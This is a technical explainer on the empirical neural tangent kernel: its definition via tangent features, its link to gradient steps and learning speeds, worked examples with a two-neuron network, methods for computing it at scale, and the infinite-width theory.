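# The empirical neural tangent kernel as a measure of how a network's sensitivity changes during training

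## What the empirical neural tangent kernel measures

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to given targets. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is a table with one entry for every pair of inputs. The entry for x and x' measures how strongly a small training step on x' changes the network's output at x. The entries depend on the current parameters, so they change during training. Researchers recompute the table at intervals to track how the network's sensitivity changes.

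Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in a limit of infinitely wide layers. The empirical neural tangent kernel is the kernel of an actual finite-width network at its current parameters. It is also called the "tangent kernel", the "finite width NTK" and, as *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) notes, the "neural network kernel".

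### Tangent features and the Jacobian

Take a network with one output f(x) and P parameters, collected in a list θ. Fix an input x and differentiate the output with respect to each parameter in turn. The result is a list of P numbers, ∇f(x), which Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, call the tangent feature of x. Each number is the rate at which the output at x rises when one parameter rises and the others stay put. If the parameters change by a small amount Δθ, the output changes by

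Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the size of Δθ.

The eNTK is the dot product of two tangent features:

K(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x')

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. It must be symmetric, K(x, x') = K(x', x), and positive semidefinite, meaning that the sum of aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is nonnegative for any weights aᵢ on the inputs. Any dot product of features meets both conditions. For the eNTK, the sum is the squared length of a weighted sum of tangent features, so it cannot be negative. Two inputs are similar under the eNTK when the same parameter changes move their outputs in the same direction, even if the inputs look nothing alike.

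For a linear model, f(x) = θ · x, the tangent feature at x is x itself, so K(x, x') = x · x' and training does not change it. In a neural network, the derivative of the output with respect to one weight usually depends on other weights, so the kernel changes as those weights change.

For N examples, stack the N tangent features as the rows of a matrix J, the Jacobian, with N rows and P columns. The whole table of kernel entries is then

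K = JJᵀ

an N×N matrix, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.

Most classifiers have several outputs, one score per class. With C outputs, each input has C tangent features and each pair of inputs has a C×C block of kernel entries instead of a single number. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, writes the entry for output i at x and output j at x' as

Kᵢⱼ(x, x') = ∇fᵢ(x) · ∇fⱼ(x')

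For a dataset of N examples and C classes, the empirical neural tangent kernel is an array of shape N×N×C×C. It has to be reduced to two dimensions before its eigenvectors can be found. Lin does this either by keeping a single class c and studying the N×N matrix K꜀꜀, or by arranging all the blocks into one NC×NC matrix. The NC×NC matrix gets large quickly. When Baratin and colleagues evaluated it on batches of 100 images in ten classes, it had a million entries.

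At finite width, the empirical neural tangent kernel is a dense matrix, as Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022) point out in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*. The blocks linking different classes are not zero, so a training step that raises the score for "cat" on one picture can raise or lower the score for "dog" on another. In the infinite-width limit, these blocks are zero, and each output trains as if it were a separate network.

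The dot product is a sum over parameters, so the kernel is also a sum of layerwise eNTKs, each from the parameters of one layer. Jeong, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *The role of parameter Jacobians in the stability of network outputs*, freeze an arbitrary set of parameter directions and let P be the projection onto the directions that remain free; the kernel JJᵀ then becomes JPJᵀ. A layerwise eNTK is the special case in which only one layer's parameters are free. The eNTK therefore depends on which parameters are trainable as well as on the network. Freezing half the layers doesn't change the network's outputs, but it makes the kernel smaller.

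### What one gradient step does

The reason for taking this particular dot product is that it falls out of gradient descent. Let the loss be a sum over training examples, L = Σ ℓ(f(x'), y'), where y' is the target for x', and write ℓ'(x') for the derivative of the loss at x' with respect to the output there. By the chain rule, the gradient of L with respect to the parameters is Σ ℓ'(x') ∇f(x'). A gradient step with learning rate η moves the parameters against it:

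Δθ = −η Σ ℓ'(x') ∇f(x')

Now put this Δθ into the formula for the change in output at any input x:

Δf(x) ≈ −η Σ K(x, x') ℓ'(x')

with the sum running over the training inputs x'. The parameters have dropped out of sight, and everything the step does to the outputs, to first order, goes through K. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gets the same result in three lines for continuous time, with a loss averaged over the data instead of summed (which divides the right-hand side by N). The account in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) is compact: the kernel matrix maps loss gradients to output increments.

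Nothing in the derivation requires x to be a training input. The identity covers held-out inputs as well, and Halverson calls the kernel "non-local" for that reason, since it carries loss information from the training points to points the network never trained on. With several outputs, the sum also runs over the outputs at x':

Δfᵢ(x) ≈ −η Σ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ(x, x') ∂ℓ/∂fⱼ(x')

The identity assumes plain gradient descent. If the step uses a random batch, the sum runs over only that batch. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's step separately, so the change in outputs depends on JMJᵀ instead of JJᵀ, where M is the diagonal matrix of those rescalings. The eNTK of a network trained with Adam still measures how the outputs respond to parameter changes, but it does not give the effect of the optimiser's next step.

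By the identity, a diagonal entry K(x, x) is the squared length of the tangent feature of x. The largest change in the output at x from moving the parameters a small distance ε is ε√K(x, x). The same entry also determines how far one training step on x moves the output at x.

An off-diagonal entry K(x, x') describes interference. If a training step on x' raises the output there, it also raises the output at x when the entry is positive, lowers it when the entry is negative, and leaves it unchanged to first order when the entry is zero. The diagonal entries bound the size of this effect, since |K(x, x')| ≤ √(K(x, x) K(x', x')). Dividing K(x, x') by this bound gives the cosine of the angle between the two tangent features. This cosine is the better measure of whether two examples use the same parameters, regardless of how strongly they use them.

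### A network with two neurons

A case small enough to do by hand shows all of this, and also where the first-order formula starts to fail. Let

f(x) = v₁·relu(w₁x) + v₂·relu(w₂x)

where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Set w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = 0.5; v₂ can be anything. At x = 1 only the first neuron is active, and the output is 0.5. At x = −1 only the second is.

With the parameters ordered v₁, w₁, v₂, w₂, the tangent feature is (1, 0.5, 0, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 0, 1, −v₂) at x = −1. No position is nonzero in both lists, so K(1, −1) = 0. The other kernel values are K(1, 1) = 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and K(−1, −1) = 1 + v₂².

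Suppose we train on x = 1 alone, with target 2. The residual, output minus target, is σ = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The loss is σ²/2, so its derivative with respect to the output is σ. For one gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1, the kernel value of 1.25 predicts that the output will change by −0.1 × 1.25 × (−1.5) = 0.1875, to 0.6875.

The actual step takes v₁ from 0.5 to 0.65 and w₁ from 1 to 1.075, so their product becomes 0.69875. The first-order formula falls short by 0.01125 because it leaves out the product of the two parameter changes, 0.15 × 0.075. This error is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so at η = 0.01 it is only 0.0001125.

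The step also changed the kernel. K(1, 1) is now 1.075² + 0.65², or about 1.578, which is about a quarter higher than before. K(−1, −1) is unchanged because the step did not change v₂ or w₂. So the network has become more responsive only at the input it trained on.

Keeping the kernel at its original value of 1.25 for both steps gives a predicted output of about 0.852 after the second step. The true output is about 0.916, so the error is nearly six times as large as it was after the first step. Re-measuring the kernel after the first step and starting from the true output there gives a prediction of 0.904, which is off by about 0.012, close to the first step's error. The eNTK is accurate locally, so it must be recomputed throughout training to stay accurate.

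### Eigenvectors and learning speeds

With thousands of examples, K has too many entries to read one by one, so researchers usually summarize it using its eigenvectors. Multiplying a list of N numbers by K generally changes their proportions. An eigenvector is a nonzero list u that K only rescales, so that Ku = λu for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. Because K is symmetric, it has N eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and any list of N numbers is a sum of multiples of them. K is also positive semidefinite, so none of its eigenvalues is negative.

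For the eNTK of a single output, an eigenvector assigns one number to each example, so it is a pattern over the dataset: high on these inputs, low on those. The residuals form such a pattern too. Under squared loss the one-step identity, applied to all training examples together, becomes

σ → (I − ηK)σ

where I is the identity matrix. Split σ into its parts along the eigenvectors, and each part evolves by itself. The part along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ gets multiplied by 1 − ηλ. Large eigenvalues therefore mark the patterns of error that the network removes quickly (as long as ηλ stays below 2, past which the part grows instead of shrinking).

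Suppose two examples each have K(x, x) = 1 and their cross-entry is 0.8. One eigenvector of the kernel matrix, with eigenvalue 1.8, represents both outputs being too high by the same amount. The other, with eigenvalue 0.2, represents one output being too high and the other too low by the same amount. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, the shared error shrinks by 18% per step and halves in three or four steps, while the opposed error shrinks by 2% per step and halves in about 34. The network therefore fits the two examples quickly if they have the same label and slowly if their labels differ, because most parameter changes move both outputs in the same direction.

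An eigenvalue can also be zero. In the two-neuron network, the tangent feature at x = 2 is twice the one at x = 1, so the kernel matrix for inputs 1 and 2 has rows (1.25, 2.5) and (2.5, 5), with eigenvalues 6.25 and 0. The eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue is (2, −1). If the residuals are a nonzero multiple of this vector, the gradient is zero and training stops with the errors still there. The network cannot remove these errors because, for positive inputs, its function is a straight line through the origin, and no such line passes through both targets.

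Baratin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any differentiable loss, one step changes the output along eigenvector u by −ηλ times the component of the loss gradient along u. They describe the eigenvalue as a local "learning speed" for that pattern. The speed is local because the kernel can change during training. If the kernel stayed constant, the factors would compound to (1 − ηλ)ᵗ after t steps, or to e^(−λt) in continuous time, and one eigendecomposition at the start would determine the whole course of training. Jeong and colleagues derive the exponential form for a frozen Jacobian and state that it does not cover the full nonlinear process, in which the Jacobian changes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly warns that theorems about the regime where the kernel barely changes may explain why very wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn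 features.

The speeds can differ widely. For a very wide network, with 10,000 neurons per layer, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues on 512 images of handwritten digits and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading eigenvector was nearly constant across the images, so the fastest change such a network can make, by a factor of about 42, is to shift all its outputs up or down together. Baratin and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for an untrained six-layer network on 50 evenly spaced points on a line. The eigenvectors were close to waves, with the frequency rising as the eigenvalue fell, and by about the tenth the eigenvalue was down to 4% of the largest. A network with that kernel fits the low-frequency parts of a target before the high-frequency ones.

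Lin extends an eigenvector to inputs outside the dataset by scoring a new input x as the sum of u(xᵢ)K(xᵢ, x) over the examples, where u(xᵢ) is the number the eigenvector assigns to example xᵢ. This turns a list of N numbers into a function of any input, which makes eigenvectors candidates for features the network has learned.

### Three things called sensitivity

The word "sensitivity" covers three different quantities in discussions of networks, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

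The diagonal entry K(x, x) measures sensitivity to the parameters, or how much the output at x moves when the parameters move. It is the squared length of the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. The entry K(x, x'), multiplied by the learning rate and the loss derivative at x', measures sensitivity to training on another example, or how much the output at x moves after a gradient step on x'. If the network already fits x' perfectly, even a large K(x, x') has no effect, because the loss derivative at x' is zero.

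Sensitivity to the input is how much the output changes when x changes, such as when a few pixels get brighter. This is the input gradient, the derivative of f with respect to x, and the eNTK does not contain it. For example, a bias added to the output contributes 1 to every entry of K but nothing to the input gradient.

In the two-neuron network, doubling w₁ to 2 and halving v₁ to 0.25 leaves the function the same at every input, and its slope at x = 1 is still 0.5. But K(1, 1) rises from 1.25 to 4.0625, and the change the kernel predicts for the training step above rises from 0.19 to 0.61. The eNTK depends on how the parameters express the function as well as on the function itself, so two networks can compute the same function while one learns more than three times as fast as the other at a given point.

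### The same eigenvalues in parameter space

K = JJᵀ compares examples by summing over parameters, while the P×P matrix JᵀJ compares parameters by summing over examples. For a network with a million parameters and a hundred examples, K is 100×100 and JᵀJ is a million by a million, but they have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If JJᵀu = λu with λ ≠ 0, multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu), so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue.

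Each eigenvector u over the examples, with eigenvalue λ, has a corresponding direction in parameter space. To first order, moving the parameters a small distance ε along that direction changes the outputs by ε√λ in the pattern u, and directions with λ = 0 don't change any output in the dataset.

In trained networks, a few parameter directions have most of the effect on the outputs. In 2020, Baratin and colleagues tested this on VGG11, a convolutional image classifier, after ten epochs of training on CIFAR-10. They perturbed the parameters along the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues and along 50 random ones, and the random perturbations barely changed the outputs. In 2025, Lin found more structure in the kernel of a small network trained on addition modulo 29, which has two blocks of 56 eigenvalues, each set off from the rest of the spectrum by a sharp drop.

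The matrix JᵀJ also appears in the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, describes how sharply the loss bends in each direction. For the squared loss summed over examples it is

H = JᵀJ + Σ σ(x) ∇²f(x)

where ∇²f(x) holds the second derivatives of the output at x. The term JᵀJ is the Gauss-Newton part. The remainder carries the residuals as factors, so it fades as the network fits its data, and near a good fit the largest eigenvalues of the eNTK are close to the sharpest curvatures of the loss.

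The Gauss-Newton part and the full Hessian can differ considerably when the network is far from fitting the data. At the start of the two-neuron example, the Gauss-Newton part for training on x = 1 has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 1.25, equal to K(1, 1). The full Hessian, with a residual of −1.5, has nonzero eigenvalues of about 1.69 and −0.44. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which v₁ and w₁ increase together, with w₁ increasing about 1.44 times as fast. The loss curves downward along this direction, while the Gauss-Newton part alone gives an upward curvature of about 0.96.

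The kernel is even less closely tied to the curvature of the loss under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian becomes JᵀDJ, where D holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, which shrink towards zero as the predictions grow confident. A classifier's kernel can therefore keep growing while the curvature of its loss falls.

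## How the kernel is computed for a real network

For a real network, the Jacobian J does not fit in memory, so K = JJᵀ cannot be computed by building J and multiplying it by its transpose. Lin calculates that for 1,000 examples, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters, J has NCP = 10¹³ entries, which take up 40,000 GB as 32-bit numbers. The kernel K is a thousand times smaller, at 100,000×100,000 entries or 40 GB. Practical methods therefore avoid storing J, and some also shrink K.

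Methods for computing the kernel rely on two operations that automatic differentiation software provides. A backward pass takes a list v with one weight per output and returns the gradient of the weighted sum of outputs, which is Jᵀv. If v is 1 for one output of one example and 0 elsewhere, the result is a single row of J. A forward-mode pass takes a small parameter change u and returns the change in outputs, Ju. Per example, each operation takes a small multiple of F, the compute needed to run the network once on one input.

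### Exact kernels, one layer at a time

Because the eNTK is the sum of the layerwise eNTKs, a program can compute one layer's gradients, add their dot products to a running total, and discard the gradients before moving to the next layer. Novak and colleagues call this Jacobian contraction. If the network in Lin's example has 20 layers of 5 million parameters each, the largest piece of J falls to 2,000 GB, and splitting the examples into batches reduces it further. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, because the program still computes 10¹⁰ kernel entries, each a dot product of length 10⁸.

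The structure of a layer can reduce the arithmetic too. Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activations a by a square weight matrix of width W, and let b hold the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the result. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then bᵢaⱼ. The W² products in the dot product of two such gradients factor, so the layerwise eNTK is

Kₗ(x, x') = (a · a')(b · b')

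At width 1,000, two dot products of length 1,000 replace one of length a million. Novak and colleagues' structured derivatives method uses this and similar shortcuts to compute the exact kernel. On a ten-layer fully connected network, it allowed widths up to eight times larger before memory ran out. The gain is less certain for convolutional networks, which reuse each weight at many positions in the image. Even so, structured derivatives were often the only way to compute the full 1000×1000 block for a pair of images in ImageNet classifiers. The method needs a hand-written rule for each kind of operation, and the 2022 JAX implementation had rules for 21 of 56.

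The factored formula also shows that the layerwise eNTK is large for two examples when the activations entering the layer are similar and the output depends on the layer's result in a similar way. Lin derives the same factorisation for the late layers of a one-layer transformer. That transformer had no normalisation layers, and the eigenvalues of its layerwise kernels differed by orders of magnitude. The layer with the largest eigenvalues dominated the total kernel, so Lin analysed the layers separately.

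### Reducing the number of outputs

For a classifier with 1,000 classes, a kernel that keeps every pair of outputs is a million times larger than one that keeps a single output. The per-class kernel K꜀꜀ keeps a single output and needs one backward pass per example, but it omits the other classes and the interference between classes. Only the full kernel, flattened to NC×NC, contains everything needed to predict a training step.

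An intermediate choice is to sum the per-class kernels. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, call the result the trace kernel. It is an N×N matrix that covers every class, but computing it still takes C backward passes per example.

For a network with C logits, the full kernel has C×C entries for each pair of the N inputs. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, reduce these to one entry by adding the logits, dividing by √C and computing the kernel of that single number. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this cuts the memory from about 1.8 terabytes to 18 gigabytes. To approximate the full kernel, they use the resulting N×N matrix for every same-class block and set the blocks between classes to zero.

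Mohamadi and colleagues prove that the relative error of this substitute shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for a fully connected network of width n, with high probability over the random initial weights. The proof assumes that the last layer's weights are independent and centred on zero, which makes the blocks between classes small, but training breaks that independence. In their measurements on four architectures, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two kernels increasingly differed in overall size and largest eigenvalue during training. Yet within 50 epochs the two kernels gave nearly identical predictions in kernel regression, which fits the labels using a fixed kernel. They had no explanation for this. The evidence therefore supports the approximation well for regression on a trained network, but poorly for tracking the kernel's size or spectrum.

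Summing the scores can also cancel what a classifier has learned. For example, if a two-class network has scores g(x) and −g(x), their sum is always zero, so the sum-of-logits kernel is zero for every pair of inputs, while the trace kernel is 2∇g(x) · ∇g(x'). More generally, the sum depends only on the average score, and raising every score by the same amount changes that average without changing the classifier's softmax probabilities.

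One way to avoid the cancellation is to multiply each class score by +1 or −1 at random, using the same signs for every input, and compute the kernel of the signed sum. *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant* (2025) proves that the terms linking different classes average to zero over repeated draws, which leaves the trace kernel. Each draw needs one backward pass per example, so ten draws on a 1,000-class model take a hundredth of the passes that the exact trace kernel needs, but the estimate has some random error.

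### Reducing the number of parameters

The remaining large number is P, the length of each gradient. Engel and colleagues shorten the gradients by multiplying each one by a random matrix with R = 10,240 rows, then take dot products of the results. This projection approximately preserves the dot products and shrinks a gradient with 100 million entries from 400 MB to 41 KB.

The projection itself takes NRP multiplications, compared with N²P for the direct dot products, so it saves arithmetic only when there are more examples than rows. With R = 10,000 rows, it needs about a fifth of the multiplications for 50,000 examples, but ten times as many for 1,000 examples, where it saves only memory. A faster projection called CountSketch assigns each parameter to one of R bins, gives it a random sign and adds up the entries in each bin, which takes about P additions per gradient. The variance of the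 estimated dot product falls as 1/R. With 10,000 rows, the typical error in the cosine between two tangent features is around 0.01, so the sketch cannot distinguish a true cosine of 0.005 from zero.

### Eigenvectors without the kernel

Finding the leading eigenvectors does not require the kernel's entries. It requires only the product of K with a chosen list v, and

Kv = J(Jᵀv)

is a backward pass followed by a forward-mode pass. In Lin's example the largest object in between is Jᵀv, which has one number per parameter and takes 0.4 GB. The product can be accumulated batch by batch.

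Lanczos iteration uses these products to approximate eigenvectors of K. It starts with a random vector and multiplies by K repeatedly, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After m products, this gives an m×m matrix whose largest eigenvalues approximate those of K. Lin uses 2k products for the top k eigenvectors, so finding 25 eigenvectors takes 50 passes over the data in each direction. The method doesn't give the small eigenvalues or the individual entries of K. One more product checks an eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ, since Ku should equal λu.

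The same products give summary numbers. For a list ξ of random signs, the average of ξ · Kξ is the trace of K (the sum of its eigenvalues), and the average squared length of Kξ is the trace of K². *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses both to estimate the participation ratio, tr(K)²/tr(K²), as an effective rank. Effective rank can also be defined as the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues, but values from the two definitions are not comparable. For eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, the participation ratio is 1.22 and the entropy version is 1.38. The gentk software described in *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) also uses only such products, and its trace estimator is most accurate when a few eigenvalues dominate the kernel.

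### Language models: from vocabulary to hidden size

A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary. Gemma-3-270M, the model Lin studied, has 262,144 outputs. With 1,024 text passages, each list v for the flattened kernel has 268 million entries, and Lanczos iteration has to store dozens of these lists.

The model computes all these outputs from a final hidden layer r of only 640 numbers, through the unembedding matrix U: f = Ur. Let Kᵣ be the kernel built from the gradients of r. For parameters before the unembedding, the output kernel is UKᵣUᵀ, with U applied to each example separately. Lin replaces it with

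K̃ = (UᵀU)^½ Kᵣ (UᵀU)^½

K̃ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the output kernel, for the same reason that JJᵀ and JᵀJ share theirs. Its eigenvectors have 655,360 entries, about 410 times fewer than those of the output kernel. Multiplying an eigenvector of K̃ by U(UᵀU)^(−½) gives the matching eigenvector of the output kernel. The reduction is exact, but it leaves out gradients with respect to U itself. Storing K̃ would still take 1.7 terabytes, so Lin combined the reduction with Lanczos iteration and computed the kernel for one weight matrix in each of the model's 18 layers.

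The costs below are for N examples, C outputs and P parameters, with constant factors left out.

| Method | Output | Time | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian contraction | NC×NC kernel | NCF + N²C²P | Nothing |
| Structured derivatives, L fully connected layers of width W | NC×NC kernel | NCF + N²C²LW + N²C³ | Nothing |
| Per-class kernel | N×N kernel | NF + N²P | All other classes |
| Trace kernel | N×N kernel | NCF + N²CP | Links between classes |
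| Sum of logits | N×N kernel | NF + N²P | Accuracy after training; opposed scores cancel |
| Sum of logits, projected to R numbers | N×N kernel | NF + NRP + N²R | The same, plus random error |
| Lanczos iteration | Top k eigenvectors | 2kNF | Single entries, small eigenvalues |
| Lanczos with the unembedding reduction | Top k eigenvectors | 2kNF, on shorter lists | The same, plus gradients of U |

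### Tracking the kernel across checkpoints

A comparison over training needs the same measurement at every saved checkpoint:

1. Choose the probe inputs once and keep them in the same order, with a second set to show how much the results depend on the draw.
2. Fix the outputs, and reuse any random signs or projection matrix. New random draws at each checkpoint add noise that looks like movement of the kernel.
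3. Differentiate the logits. If loss gradients are also of interest, store their kernel separately.
4. Switch normalisation layers to evaluation mode and turn off dropout.
5. Compute the kernel at initialisation and at each checkpoint. Record its trace, then divide by the trace before comparing shapes.

Step 3 matters because, for a single output, the kernel of the loss gradients is ℓ'(x)ℓ'(x')K(x, x'). Under squared loss, if the residual on an example falls from 1 to 0.01 while K(x, x) doubles, the corresponding entry of the loss-gradient kernel falls by a factor of 5,000 even though the network has become more sensitive.

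Step 4 is needed because batch normalisation, in training mode, rescales activations using the mean and spread of the current batch. The output at x then depends on the other inputs in the batch, so K(x, x') no longer depends only on x and x'. Evaluation mode uses stored averages instead. The resulting kernel describes the network in the mode used for prediction and can differ from the kernel that governs the actual training step.

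The kernel's scale needs to be recorded separately because common comparisons, including kernel distance, ignore it. Engel and colleagues divide each entry by the lengths of the two gradients, which sets every diagonal entry to 1. This works for finding similar examples, but it removes differences in sensitivity between inputs as well as the kernel's overall growth.

### Choices that change the answer

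Centring subtracts the average tangent feature from every tangent feature before the dot products are computed. The two examples whose kernel has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it give eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. Centring removes the 1.8, which comes from the direction the examples share, and leaves the 0.2, a tenth of the original trace. The uncentred kernel gives the effect of a gradient step, while the centred one describes how the network separates inputs and prevents a large constant component from making two otherwise different kernels look alike.

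Adding an example to the sample can never lower the kernel's largest eigenvalue or raise its smallest, so the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest, can never fall. Novak and colleagues list studies that estimated it from 32, 48 and 128 examples, so those values are not comparable. Sample size may also affect conclusions about timing. Mohamadi and colleagues used all of CIFAR-10 and found that regression accuracy with the kernel kept changing until epoch 150 in some convolutional networks. This contrasts with earlier work by Fort and colleagues, who used 500 images. The two studies also used different kernels, so sample size is only one possible cause of the difference. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) reduces the number of examples by replacing the dataset with a small synthetic summary.

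The kernel depends on how the network is parametrised, even when the function and its effective weights are the same. If the code stores a weight w as w = cu and trains u, the derivative with respect to u is c times the derivative with respect to w, so that weight's contribution to the kernel is multiplied by c². The NTK parametrisation sets c to one over the square root of the number of inputs to the layer. For a first layer reading 784 pixels and a hidden layer reading 10,000 neurons, the factors c² are 1/784 and 1/10,000, which increases the first layer's kernel relative to the hidden layer's by a factor of about 13. Mohamadi and colleagues used the standard parametrisation (c = 1) because their networks trained poorly with the NTK parametrisation.

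With Adam, the next step follows the kernel K_M = JMJᵀ instead of the eNTK. Adam divides each parameter's step by √s + ε, where s is a running average of that parameter's squared gradient and ε is a small constant. If we leave out momentum, M is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/(√s + ε). Saved optimiser states contain s, so a program can multiply each gradient entry by the square root of the corresponding diagonal entry of M and then use any of the dot-product methods above.

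In the two-neuron network, the loss gradient at x = 1 was −1.5 for v₁ and −0.75 for w₁. On Adam's first step, √s equals the absolute value of each parameter's gradient, so K_M(1, 1) = 1²/1.5 + 0.5²/0.75 = 1, compared with 1.25 for the eNTK. Both parameters move by the full learning rate. Doubling the residual would halve K_M without changing the step, so K_M depends on the loss as well as the network.

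*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) approximates early Adam training by keeping only the sign of each gradient entry. A step on x' then changes the output at x in proportion to ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x')), which is 1.5 in the two-neuron example. This kernel is not symmetric, which makes regression with it difficult, so the paper also uses a symmetric version. It cites a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general when the batch size is large, for example late in training. Momentum is a further difficulty because each step then depends on earlier gradients, and weight decay changes the outputs without going through any kernel. Lin trained the modular-addition networks with AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay, but analysed the plain JJᵀ. Its eigenvalues are therefore not the speeds at which those networks learned.

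## Why the kernel is fixed at infinite width and moves at finite width

In the two-neuron network, a single training step raised K(1, 1) by about a quarter. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the same change in the output requires only a tiny change in each weight, so the tangent features barely change. Jacot and colleagues proved that the change in these features approaches zero as the layer widths approach infinity. How closely a real network follows this result depends on its width, depth, output scale and parametrisation.

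### The infinite-width theorem

The theorem covers fully connected networks under the NTK parametrisation. Every parameter starts as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of its number of inputs. The activation function's first and second derivatives must be bounded. The depth and dataset stay fixed while the hidden widths go to infinity, one layer after another. Training runs for a fixed time under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

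Under these assumptions, the eNTK at initialisation converges to the infinite-width NTK, a deterministic kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the initial variance of the parameters. The eNTK stays at this limit throughout training if the size of the loss gradients, added up over the training time, stays bounded. Squared loss meets this condition because the residuals only shrink.

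Jacot and colleagues build the limit one layer at a time. For two inputs, let Σ be the covariance of the new layer's outputs over the random weights, and let Σ̇ be the average product of the activation function's slopes. Then

K(new) = K(old) · Σ̇ + Σ

where the first term comes from the earlier layers' parameters and the second from the new layer's own. Both Σ and Σ̇ are averages over many neurons, so the law of large numbers removes their randomness. Training does not disturb these averages because each neuron's activation changes by an amount that shrinks with the width. The small changes still add up in the output, so the lower layers do contribute to learning.

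The theorem does not cover ReLU, because ReLU has no second derivative at zero, but Jacot and colleagues doubted that the smoothness condition was necessary and used ReLU in their experiments. In one of them, after 200 steps at a learning rate of 1, the kernel of a four-layer network had visibly grown at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000.

### Why a fixed kernel means kernel regression

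With a constant K and squared loss, the residuals on the training data obey dσ/dt = −Kσ, so σ(t) = e^(−Kt)σ(0). For a new input x, let k(x) be the list of kernel values between x and the training inputs. Its output changes at the rate −k(x) · σ(t). If K has no zero eigenvalues, the residuals add up over all time to K⁻¹σ(0), which gives the final output

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) · K⁻¹(y − f₀)

where f₀(x) is the initial output at x, and y and f₀ without an argument list the targets and initial outputs on the training data. If the initial outputs are zero, this is k(x) · K⁻¹y, the standard formula for kernel regression without regularisation.

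If the two examples with K(x, x) = 1 and a cross-entry of 0.8 have targets 1 and −1, then K⁻¹y = (5, −5). For a new input whose kernel values with the two examples are 0.9 and 0.8, the prediction is 5 × 0.9 − 5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The targets affect the two coefficients but not which inputs count as similar.

When the initial outputs are not zero, the prediction also includes f₀(x) − k(x) · K⁻¹f₀. This term is zero on the training inputs and depends on the random initial weights elsewhere. Two networks with different seeds therefore give the same outputs on the training data but can give different outputs on new inputs, even at infinite width.

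Researchers call training with a nearly constant eNTK the kernel regime, or lazy training. In the feature-learning regime, or rich training, the kernel changes substantially, so the training data influence which inputs the network treats as similar.

### The kernel's equation of motion

Under gradient flow on the summed squared loss, the parameters move at the rate dθ/dt = −Σ σ(z)∇f(z), with the sum running over the training inputs z. By the chain rule, any quantity that depends on the parameters changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times dθ/dt. For the kernel entry K(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x'), this gives

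dK(x, x')/dt = −Σ T(x, x', z) σ(z)

T(x, x', z) = ∇f(x)ᵀ ∇²f(x') ∇f(z) + ∇f(x')ᵀ ∇²f(x) ∇f(z)

T is the third-order tangent tensor. Its entry for inputs x, x' and z measures how much training on z changes the kernel entry for x and x'. For other losses, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces σ(z).

Without weight decay, the kernel changes only if the outputs depend nonlinearly on the parameters and some residuals are nonzero, so it stops changing once the network fits its data exactly. Weight decay can keep moving the parameters, and therefore the kernel, after that point, as happens during grokking. How the kernel changes also depends on the labels, because two networks with the same initial weights but different targets have different residuals.

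### An exactly solvable network

For a two-layer linear network with a single input equal to 1, the equation of motion has an exact solution. Let

f = u · v/√n

where u holds the n first-layer weights and v the n second-layer weights. The derivative of f with respect to u is v/√n, and the derivative with respect to v is u/√n, so the kernel is a single number:

λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n

The third-order tensor is T = 4f/n. With target y and σ = f − y, gradient flow gives

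df/dt = −λσ and dλ/dt = −4fσ/n

Dividing the second equation by the first removes both the time and the residual, leaving dλ/df = 4f/(nλ). It follows that

λ² − 4f²/n = constant

This holds only for slow training. Large learning rates break the conservation law and can make the kernel shrink abruptly.

If every weight starts from a normal distribution with variance 1, λ starts near 2. Training from f = 0 and λ = 2 to the target y multiplies the kernel by √(1 + y²/n). At width n = 100, the kernel grows by 0.5% for a target of 1 and by 41% for a target of 10. Whether the network is in the kernel regime therefore depends, in this example, on the size of the target relative to √n, not on width alone.

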